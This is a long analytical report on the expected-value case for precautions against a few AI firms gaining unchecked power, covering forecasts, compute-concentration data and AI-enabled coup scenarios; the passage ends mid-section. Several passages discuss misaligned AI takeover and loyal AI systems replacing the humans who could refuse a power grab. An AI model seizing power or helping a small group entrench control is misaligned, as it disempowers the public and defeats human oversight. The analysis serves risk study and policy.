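# Small chances of transformative AI under the control of a few firms: the expected-value argument and how to evaluate it

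## The argument and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. According to the expected-value argument, society should take precautions now against these firms gaining too much power, even if the technical advance that would give them that power is unlikely. Similarly, a town may sensibly build a wall against a flood that most of its residents will never see, provided that the wall costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent.

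There is no canonical statement of it. Its parts turn up in executives' essays and interviews, in policy writing and in one careers organisation's ranking of the world's problems, mostly without numbers. In standard form it runs as follows:

1. There is a non-negligible chance that transformative AI will arrive within a stated period.
2. If it arrives, there is a non-negligible chance that a few firms will control it without effective outside checks.
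3. If a few firms control it in this way, there is a non-negligible chance that they will do great and lasting harm with it.
4. The probability of that harm, multiplied by its size, is a large expected loss.
5. Some available precaution would reduce the expected loss by more than the precaution costs, and a precaution of that kind is worth taking.

Conclusion: precaution is justified now.

People who put the argument informally tend to go straight from premise 4 to the conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow without premise 5. If nobody can reduce a large expected loss, its size gives no reason to spend anything on reducing it. Premise 5 also contains a rule of choice (take the option with the better expected value) that many philosophers reject for some kinds of gamble. Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts, and premise 4 is arithmetic that depends on how one measures harm. A person can therefore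 accept every forecast and still reject the conclusion.

### Transformative AI and concentrated control

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the rest of this report, "the advance" means the arrival of transformative AI within the stated period. Because the definition is based on AI's effects on society, a system could outperform every human expert in a laboratory and still not qualify because hardly anyone used it.

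The heads of the leading companies speak of AI on this scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares AI's reach in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to what nuclear weapons did to geopolitics and the industrial revolution did to economic life. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects what people do with AI to dwarf what they did with steam engines or electricity. Often, though, these writers mean something more specific than a big effect. Amodei writes of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes millions of superintelligent systems thinking many times faster than humans. Such systems would presumably be transformative, but the definition does not require them. If premise 1 is plausible because it is read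 modestly, as predicting change on the scale of the industrial revolution, then premises 2 and 3 cannot assume a country of geniuses.

Concentrated control means that a few firms, or the few people who run them, decide what the most capable AI does, without effective outside checks. Courts, regulators, elected governments and strong rivals can all serve as checks. A firm that owns the world's best model does not have concentrated control if a regulator can stop it from using the model. But a rule is not an effective check if no official can tell what the firm is doing. The definition includes the people who run the firms because control may also narrow inside a company. 80,000 Hours points out that as AI systems replace employees, a very small number of those who remain could come to wield the whole organisation's power.

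### Extreme power concentration

Concentrated control need not harm anyone. The worst outcome it might lead to is extreme power concentration, which has a stricter definition. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the AI governance writers Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, borrows from the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

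Acquisition can result from uneven access to the best models or to the chips and data centres that run them. It can also result from market position, for example when a developer sells its systems to everyone but keeps almost all of the economic gain. According to Stead and Hobbs, disempowerment may be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people can know and believe).

Their account of entrenchment is the part most specific to AI. Rulers and company heads have always needed people who could desert them, such as generals, officials, boards and senior executives. Ordinary citizens could withhold their labour or refuse to fight. Leaders died, and their successors changed course. Loyal AI systems could remove each of these limits, since a leader could act through them directly, run the economy and the army with few humans, and leave behind machines that keep to the leader's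 values.

The definition requires all three components. A firm that acquired enormous power and used it well would not meet it, nor would one that abused its power for five years and then lost it to a hostile legislature. The components fit the standard form fairly well, with acquisition in premise 2 and disempowerment and entrenchment in premise 3. But premise 3 is slightly broader than the definition. It would include a company that captured the government of one medium-sized country for two generations, which would do great and lasting harm without disempowering most people on Earth.

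The definition also doesn't require the small group to be a firm, and much of the writing on this subject is mainly about governments. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He concedes that it is awkward for him to include AI companies. He ranks them below states because, although they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with a huge number of users, they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least arouse suspicion. The probability that anyone will use AI to concentrate power includes the risk from governments, so it is too high to use for premises 2 and 3, which concern only firms.

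### Two neighbouring risks

A misaligned takeover is an event in which AI systems themselves seize power against human wishes. Under concentrated control, the danger is that the systems may do exactly what their owners ask. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably should lower the risk of a misaligned takeover, but it does not by itself stop a bad instruction from the person in charge, and it could make a human power grab easier to carry out. 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI as its top problem and treats human power grabs separately, while noting that some of the same dynamics drive both. It also describes how each risk can reduce the other. People who suspect that their AI might turn on them have a reason not to attempt a coup with it, and a developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety. A calculation about firms should leave the harm of a misaligned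 takeover out of its total, but if a policy lowers one risk by raising the other, the calculation has to include that tradeoff.

An ordinary monopolist raises prices, squeezes suppliers and lobbies, but a state can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. AI already has markets of this sort. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares bear on premise 2, but they do not show that any of these firms can override a government. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output. The boundary between monopoly and political power is not perfectly sharp, however. Amodei cites the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as times when companies captured the state or took on some of its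 functions, and concludes that AI cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies. These cases give premise 3 some historical support, but they are weaker evidence for permanence, because governments eventually curbed the companies.

### Who holds the premises

Both executives have said publicly that their own industry may concentrate power. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading companies that grow so fast. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

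In April 2026 Altman described two possible futures, one in which a few companies use and control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and said the second was much better. On 14 September he posted on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, summarises these as humans losing control of AI and AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country. The longer text in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) gives "one lab ending up with too much power" as an example. Altman drew the same distinction in a conversation with the podcaster Raj Shamani, and added that he did not think it would be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*.

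These statements carry some weight because they are admissions by people whose own firms would be among the few. But warning that a product might confer dominion over the world also advertises its importance, and Altman's remedy of putting general AI into as many hands as possible is what OpenAI sells. Amodei rejects this kind of suspicion; Angelo quotes him as saying that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". Neither man attached a probability to the outcome in these remarks, and Amodei's February comments concerned a concentration that already exists and did not mention lasting abuse. The statements show that well-informed insiders take premises 2 and 3 seriously, but they are very little help in estimating how likely either premise is.

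80,000 Hours offers the fullest defence in its profile. It argues that automation could give a few organisations most of the power to earn money and get things done, that a small group could turn this into political power, and that the result would be enormous harm that would probably be hard to reverse. It puts a fair bit of weight on the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and admits that its more specific arguments for harm feel "more brittle". It also doubts that anyone yet knows what works, and advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now, leaving direct work to those well placed for it.

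None of these sources bases its case about concentrated power on the chance being small. 80,000 Hours considers some of the mechanisms "decently likely", and Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely within a year or two if present trends continue. One can still make the small-chance argument after conceding a great deal to the sceptic. Amodei comes closest to making it when he discusses a different subject, AI-assisted biological catastrophe. He writes that such risks may seem unlikely but are worth treating as a first-class concern because the consequences would be so large.

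### Expected value and a worked example

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which add up to 1, and values v₁ to vₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000, with no loss otherwise, has an expected value of minus £100. This is the average result over many such gambles, and people dispute how far it should guide a choice that the world faces only once. Expected loss is calculated the same way but leaves out any benefits that the same events might bring.

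The harm in the argument requires several things to happen in succession, so its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, a conditional probability being the chance of one event given that another has happened:

P(harm) = P(advance) × P(control, given the advance) × P(lasting abuse, given that control).

The unit for adding up harm is the world-year, which is all the welfare that the world's people have in one year. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates, and no expert has endorsed them. Later sections test each one.

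| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of the advance within 15 years | 5% |
| Chance of concentrated control, given the advance | 20% |
| Chance of lasting abuse, given that control | 30% |
| Share of world welfare lost during the abuse | 30% |
| Duration of the abuse | 100 years |
| Effect of a safeguard on the probability of harm | halves it |
| Cost of the safeguard | 0.02 world-years |

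The first three figures multiply to 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, so on these numbers this harm has a 0.3% chance of happening. If it does happen, the world loses 30% of its welfare for 100 years, which comes to 30 world-years. (This 30% is the size of the loss and is separate from the 30% chance of abuse.) The expected loss is 0.003 × 30 = 0.09 world-years, or about 33 days of the whole world's welfare.

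The safeguard lowers the probability from 0.3% to 0.15%, which saves 0.045 world-years in expectation, or about 16 days. It also reduces welfare by 0.02 world-years, or about a week of everyone's welfare, whether or not the advance ever comes. The net gain is 0.025 world-years, or about nine days, so the safeguard is worth having by the rule in premise 5.

The margin in the safeguard's favor is limited. With the other figures fixed, the safeguard stops being worthwhile if the chance of the advance falls below about 2.2%, or if it removes less than about 22% of the risk, where the example assumes half. However, a century is a conservative duration for a disempowerment that nobody can reverse, and a longer one would raise the expected loss in proportion. The example is also far from Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward at odds close to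 zero. The example's probability of 0.3% is small, but engineers and insurers routinely deal with smaller ones.

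## How likely a transformative advance is

The worked example gives the advance a 5% chance within 15 years. Whether that is low depends on what counts as the advance. Forecasters have published many dates for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), but they define it differently. Most define it by what AI will be able to do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on society.

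### The forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to the question closest to premise 1. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If a transformative advance must be at least as large as agriculture, its chance by 2040 is therefore 35%, which is seven times the example's figure over nearly the same period. If it only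 has to match electricity, the chance is 70%. The superforecasters gave almost the same answers as the experts, while members of the public expected less.

The panel also made forecasts about AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

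AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. In the latest survey, published in September 2026, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation an even chance only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably fill every occupation. That makes the 56-year gap hard to explain, and the researchers who ran the survey say the reason for it is unclear.

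The survey's date has moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Respondents gave the latest answers in December 2024, before they could see any of the systems released since. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. Producing a single date also takes some judgement, because an analyst has to fit a probability curve to each person's few answers and then choose how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

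Forecasters on the public website Metaculus expect earlier dates. Their 2026 medians were September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a general one, with a 25% chance that the general system arrives after October 2036. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of June 2033 for the general system, so the median moved about two and a half years earlier in a year or less. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, uses criteria copied from Metaculus, which include reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. A system could pass that test without changing the economy much.

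The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when an earlier milestone will arrive: the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland, each about a year and a half sooner than three months before. In August 2026 the group shortened its timelines slightly again, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary pause would delay the milestone. Even an automated coder would not change most of the world's work at first.

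In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet, so by AGI those respondents must mean something other than the advance described in premise 1.

### Converting between horizons

Forecasts with different end dates are not comparable until someone converts them to the same period. On the panel's AGI question, an 80% chance that it happens before 2100, multiplied by a one-half chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives roughly 40% by 2050. That is about 24 years away. Suppose that the yearly chance, h, is the same in every year until the event occurs, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The chance of the event within T years is then

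P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

With P = 0.40 and T = 24, h is about 2.1% a year. The same h gives a 10% chance over five years and 27% over fifteen. A person can therefore report the same belief as 2%, 10%, 27% or 40%, and whether it sounds remote or serious depends mostly on the period they choose.

One of the conversion's two simplifications is to assume a constant yearly chance. The panel's other answers provide a check on this. Multiplying the quartile probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The implied yearly chance is about 1.7% until 2039 and about 2.6% from then until 2050. The experts apparently expect the yearly chance to rise, so the five-year figure should be slightly lower, nearer 8% than 10%.

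The other simplification, multiplying two panel medians, could matter more. The median answers to two questions may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of its coming by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 70%, 20% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of about 67%, 16% and 25%, so the true median is 25%. Without the individual answers, the 40% is only a rough guide to what a typical panelist believes.

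The table gives the forecasts over the same two time horizons. The figures in the first four rows are based on a constant hazard from the date of the survey, and the bounds in the last two come directly from the forecasters' published dates.

| Forecaster | Event | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Impact at level 9 or 10 | 14% | 36% |
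| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 10% | 27% |
| AI Impacts respondents | High-level machine intelligence | 18% | 44% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Full automation of labor | 5% | 13% |
| Metaculus forecasters | General AI system | over 50% | over 75% |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | over 60% | over 80% |

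Even the lowest 15-year figure is more than twice the example's 5%, and few people who make forecasts about AI would give a number that low.

### The dispute over priors

A sceptic may answer that these numbers only reflect what people interested in AI believe. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for concern without relying on them. He writes about artificial superintelligence, which is a stronger condition than transformative AI. He argues that no barrier in principle prevents it and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He then argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precaution.

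A commenter writing as fergusq replied that a reasonable starting estimate, or prior, is low. Superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for a particular decade is far below 1% until evidence raises it, and fergusq sees little or no such evidence. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in one without such signs.

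According to fergusq, recent progress is less impressive than it looks because neural networks, gradient descent and backpropagation are old ideas, the transformer architecture of 2017 is the only major innovation of the past decade, and the rest is scaling and incremental improvement. Fast early progress is also weak evidence of how far a field still has to go. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, might do. Engineers did not complete ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer, until 1945.

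Chappell accepted the example but thought it compatible with his claim. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have left a 1% chance that it wouldn't. Chappell suggested imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the 100 greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before superintelligence. He thought no one could credibly deny that the present would be on it. If superintelligence comes directly out of one of those periods, and each is equally likely to produce it, the present period has a 1% chance of doing so. This assumes that superintelligence will arrive at all and that a famous breakthrough will immediately precede it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions are true ends up with 0.5%.

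Chappell seems right that an even spread over decades is a poor prior, since it gives the 1720s and the 2020s the same probability. The remaining disagreement is over "whether the current tech is relevant for ASI or not". fergusq says everything depends on this, and judges that it is not relevant. Another commenter, David Mathers, objected that this judgement could be wrong, given that well-informed people disagree with it. Simple arithmetic supports him, since a 10% chance that current methods are relevant, times a 10% chance that they lead to superintelligence within a decade if they are, already gives 1%. An estimate far below that requires being very confident on at least one of the two points.

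Playtech reports that 52.4% of researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% think current methods are enough and 26.2% think they may be. For superintelligence, 69.6% think a breakthrough is necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. These percentages are rough because the poll had only 103 respondents. They suggest that fergusq's view of current methods is common, but not that near-certainty about it is. Of the same researchers, 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so needing a breakthrough does not make it remote.

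Neither side can settle this disagreement by waiting. Another commenter in the thread under Chappell's post, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that if the next decade passes without superintelligence, a person who gave it a 2% chance and a person who gave it a 0.002% chance can both still claim to have been right.

### What the evidence from 2026 does to a low prior

By Bayes' rule, a person updates a prior by multiplying its odds by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the advance is coming divided by its probability if the advance is not coming. Someone who starts at 0.1% for the coming decade needs a ratio of about 10 to reach 1%, and about 50 to reach 5%. Evidence can therefore raise a low prior substantially, but only if one would rarely see such evidence in a decade of ordinary progress.

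Automated AI research is the most promising candidate for a transformative advance. If AI systems can do the work of improving AI, the remaining steps may go faster, and it matters less that there are many of them. People disagree about how much faster. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Because of this disagreement, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters on the question (METR 2025).

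The AI Futures Project tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the measurements vary widely. The lowest figures, 1.04 to 1.2, come from a METR study that probably understated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, employees' own estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The size of that increase is uncertain, because the 2025 figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo estimates the uplift at 2.

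Kokotajlo extrapolates from an uplift of 2, assuming that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from METR's uplift of 1.04 would take about 44 months, and starting from Anthropic's 4 would take about 13. The disputed measurements therefore shift the date by two or three years at most. The date depends mostly on whether uplift keeps growing at the assumed rate, which is based on a short run of survey answers. If each doubling took a year, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become more than four years, and if uplift levelled off at 5, the automated coder would never arrive in this model.

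Faster coding doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to choose experiments, find the computing power to run them and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate that AI speeds up research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7. It currently models the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI performance, as rising by 15 points a year, and thinks that AI has begun to contribute noticeably to that pace. If AI were already strongly accelerating its own development, the rate would be increasing rather than steady. The group also found that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario of very rapid progress, which many readers would have thought extravagant.

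There is more evidence on how well people forecast benchmark scores, and experts have tended to guess too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Experts said 3.4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had finished. Yet the experts' average forecast for AI's impact on society in 2040 rose by only 0.2 of a level on the Richter scale in nine months. They apparently do not think that higher test scores translate directly into the social change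 that would make an advance transformative.

Together, this evidence plausibly supports a ratio of 10. A randomly chosen decade would be unlikely to combine shortening timelines, progress that outpaces forecasts, and AI that does a real share of the programming at the companies building it. A ratio of 50 is harder to defend, because the comparison has to include periods of rapid progress that later stalled, and much of the evidence so far would look the same in such a period.

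### The floor

The argument requires only a floor, meaning a figure that the probability is very unlikely to be below, so there is no need to choose among these forecasts. Any higher probability only adds to the expected loss. In the running example, the safeguard stops being worthwhile below about 2.2% over 15 years, and every row of the table is well above that. At the 35% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to the highest levels of impact, the expected loss would be 0.63 world-years instead of 0.09, provided the other figures stayed the same. They might change, because the speed of the advance also affects who ends up controlling it.

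A sceptic's figure can be above or below the break-even point. Chappell's figure of 1% within five years becomes about 3% over 15 years at a constant hazard, which is high enough to justify the safeguard. His weaker version, 1% within a decade, becomes only 1.5%, and the safeguard would then leave the world worse off by about two days' worth of welfare. (Both versions concern superintelligence, so the chance of a merely transformative system should be somewhat higher.) If the safeguard's burden were a tenth as large, however, it would break even at about 0.2%. Calling the chance "non-negligible" is therefore too vague to support the argument, because how small a chance one can neglect depends on the burden of acting on it.

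If the floor is wrong, the argument fails at its first premise. One easy mistake is to set the floor at 1% simply because nobody can rule the advance out. The same is true of countless imagined technologies, and people cannot take costly precautions against all of them. Mathers responds that the companies leading the science have made general AI their goal and that outsiders keep giving them large sums to pursue it. But he also expects those companies to lie to some degree in their own interest, so their statements support a floor less strongly than the measurements do.

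The other mistake is to treat the probability of an easier event as a minimum for the probability of a transformative advance, for instance by using the Metaculus date for a general AI system as the date for the advance.

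## How an advance could leave control with a few firms

In the worked example, the advance has a 20% chance of leaving a few firms in control of the most capable AI without effective outside checks. A few companies already dominate each stage of making AI, from chips to finished models. But different companies dominate different stages, they depend on one another, and governments can still overrule them. A few firms could gain unchecked control only if the advance weakened these constraints.

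### The industry today

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that train and run AI. The 83% that Stead and Hobbs report is its share of the market by value. Its share of computing power is somewhat over 60%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's higher prices probably explain much of the gap. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip is roughly two-thirds as fast as Nvidia's H100, so Amazon pays about $6,000 for the computing power of one H100, which sells for over $20,000. These figures are uncertain because most chip designers do not say how many chips they sell. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia also faces growing competition from AMD, Broadcom and Google.

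Chip fabrication is more concentrated than chip design. Taiwan has more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, cites 92%, from a 2023 working paper for the US International Trade Commission. Both figures are for Taiwan as a whole, although Stead and Hobbs give about 90% for TSMC alone. Among foundries that only make chips for other firms, TSMC's market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. But its rivals Intel and Samsung both brought out devices using the newest 2-nanometre process before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's dominance also makes AI developers all dependent on the same supplier, rather than giving them control over anyone.

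Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total, while Chinese companies together own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which seems too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta's share at roughly 10%, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined. Their figure may come from a post in which Epoch AI gave "about two-thirds" as the share of all five companies.

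The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column is based on a worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, which is Epoch's figure if chips take three months to install.

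| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

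By these estimates, the five developers together used about 38% of the total, and none was far ahead of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic are more vulnerable than you would expect from the quality of their models, because they would struggle to replace a major cloud supplier quickly.

However, their share could grow fast. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In what it calls a naive illustration, Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% between them and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Once the two companies had absorbed the spare computing capacity, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if that spending more than doubled every year, which would require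 AI to accelerate the whole economy.

The cost of training also keeps most organisations away from the frontier. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4, which it describes as the most expensive model at the time. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because the initial cost is enormous and serving another customer costs little. It reports that frontier development costs rise by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three. If the price of computing stayed the same, matching a $480 million model would cost about $160 million a year later and $53 million a year after that. Many more organisations can therefore afford to be a year or two behind than can afford to lead.

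### Automated research and the size of a lead

Being a year or two behind might matter much more if AI took over AI research. The first company to automate its research would improve its models faster, the better models would speed up the research again, and rivals would fall further behind until they automated too. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after full automation as the previous three years did. A rival four months behind would then face a gap in capability as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

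This lead might not last. A rival that automated its research four months later and got the same boost would be four months behind the leader, and the gap in capability would shrink as soon as the leader's progress slowed. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use it in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues suggest it could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors, or sabotage their work.

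There is little recent sign that leading in AI helps a developer extend its lead. Epoch AI found in 2026 that first place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, and that open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. Davidson and colleagues list other reasons the number of developers might grow, including cheap imitation, theft of models and growing profits that attract new entrants. In the data they cite, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. But they still think the forces reducing the number of frontier developers are stronger.

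All of this evidence comes from a period in which people did or directed most of the research, so it cannot rule out a later change. A four-month lag is trivial at today's pace but would be three years' worth of progress under Davidson's fast scenario. But research also needs experiments, which require chips. A leader with 11% of the world's computing power would have to make faster progress than competitors who could buy or rent much of the rest. The feedback could also be weak or end early, in which case the laggards would catch up.

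Governments might reduce the number of developers. Davidson and colleagues note that a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could merge the leading efforts into one. That would concentrate control, but mainly in the state. This scenario would count toward premise 2 only if company executives ran the project in practice.

### Access to the best models

A firm can also get ahead by keeping its best model to itself. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but had still not released it the following April. Davidson and colleagues expect longer delays for the capabilities that would help most in seizing power, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, because making those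 public would be dangerous. Delaying release can therefore be a sound safety policy and still widen the gap between insiders and everyone else.

Access could narrow inside the companies too. Researchers now need powerful models, often versions with few safeguards, to do their jobs. If AI replaced the researchers, companies would lose that reason to share access, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted use, citing productivity or security. Outsiders might not know how capable the internal models were. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, companies had voluntarily committed to share such information but had no duty to publish it.

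Competition works against secrecy because an unreleased model earns no money from customers. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products. These have about a billion users, many of whom would leave if OpenAI held back its best model while its rivals sold theirs. This pressure would weaken if a model became more valuable as an in-house researcher than as a product. Open-weight models also limit the benefit of secrecy, though they lag four months behind released models and could lag further behind the companies' internal ones. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that profiting from an open model still takes capital. A free model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run many copies of it.

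### Replacing the people who could refuse

80,000 Hours describes three ways an advantage in AI could turn into political power. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. Economic forces could make someone rich enough to influence or ignore institutions. Epistemic interference could leave most people less able to understand events and act together. These routes could reinforce each other.

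Power grabs have been difficult partly because, like other large undertakings, they require many people, some of whom can refuse to cooperate, resign or tell a journalist. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon has about 1.5 million workers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, if the systems use computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Each AI worker could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American.

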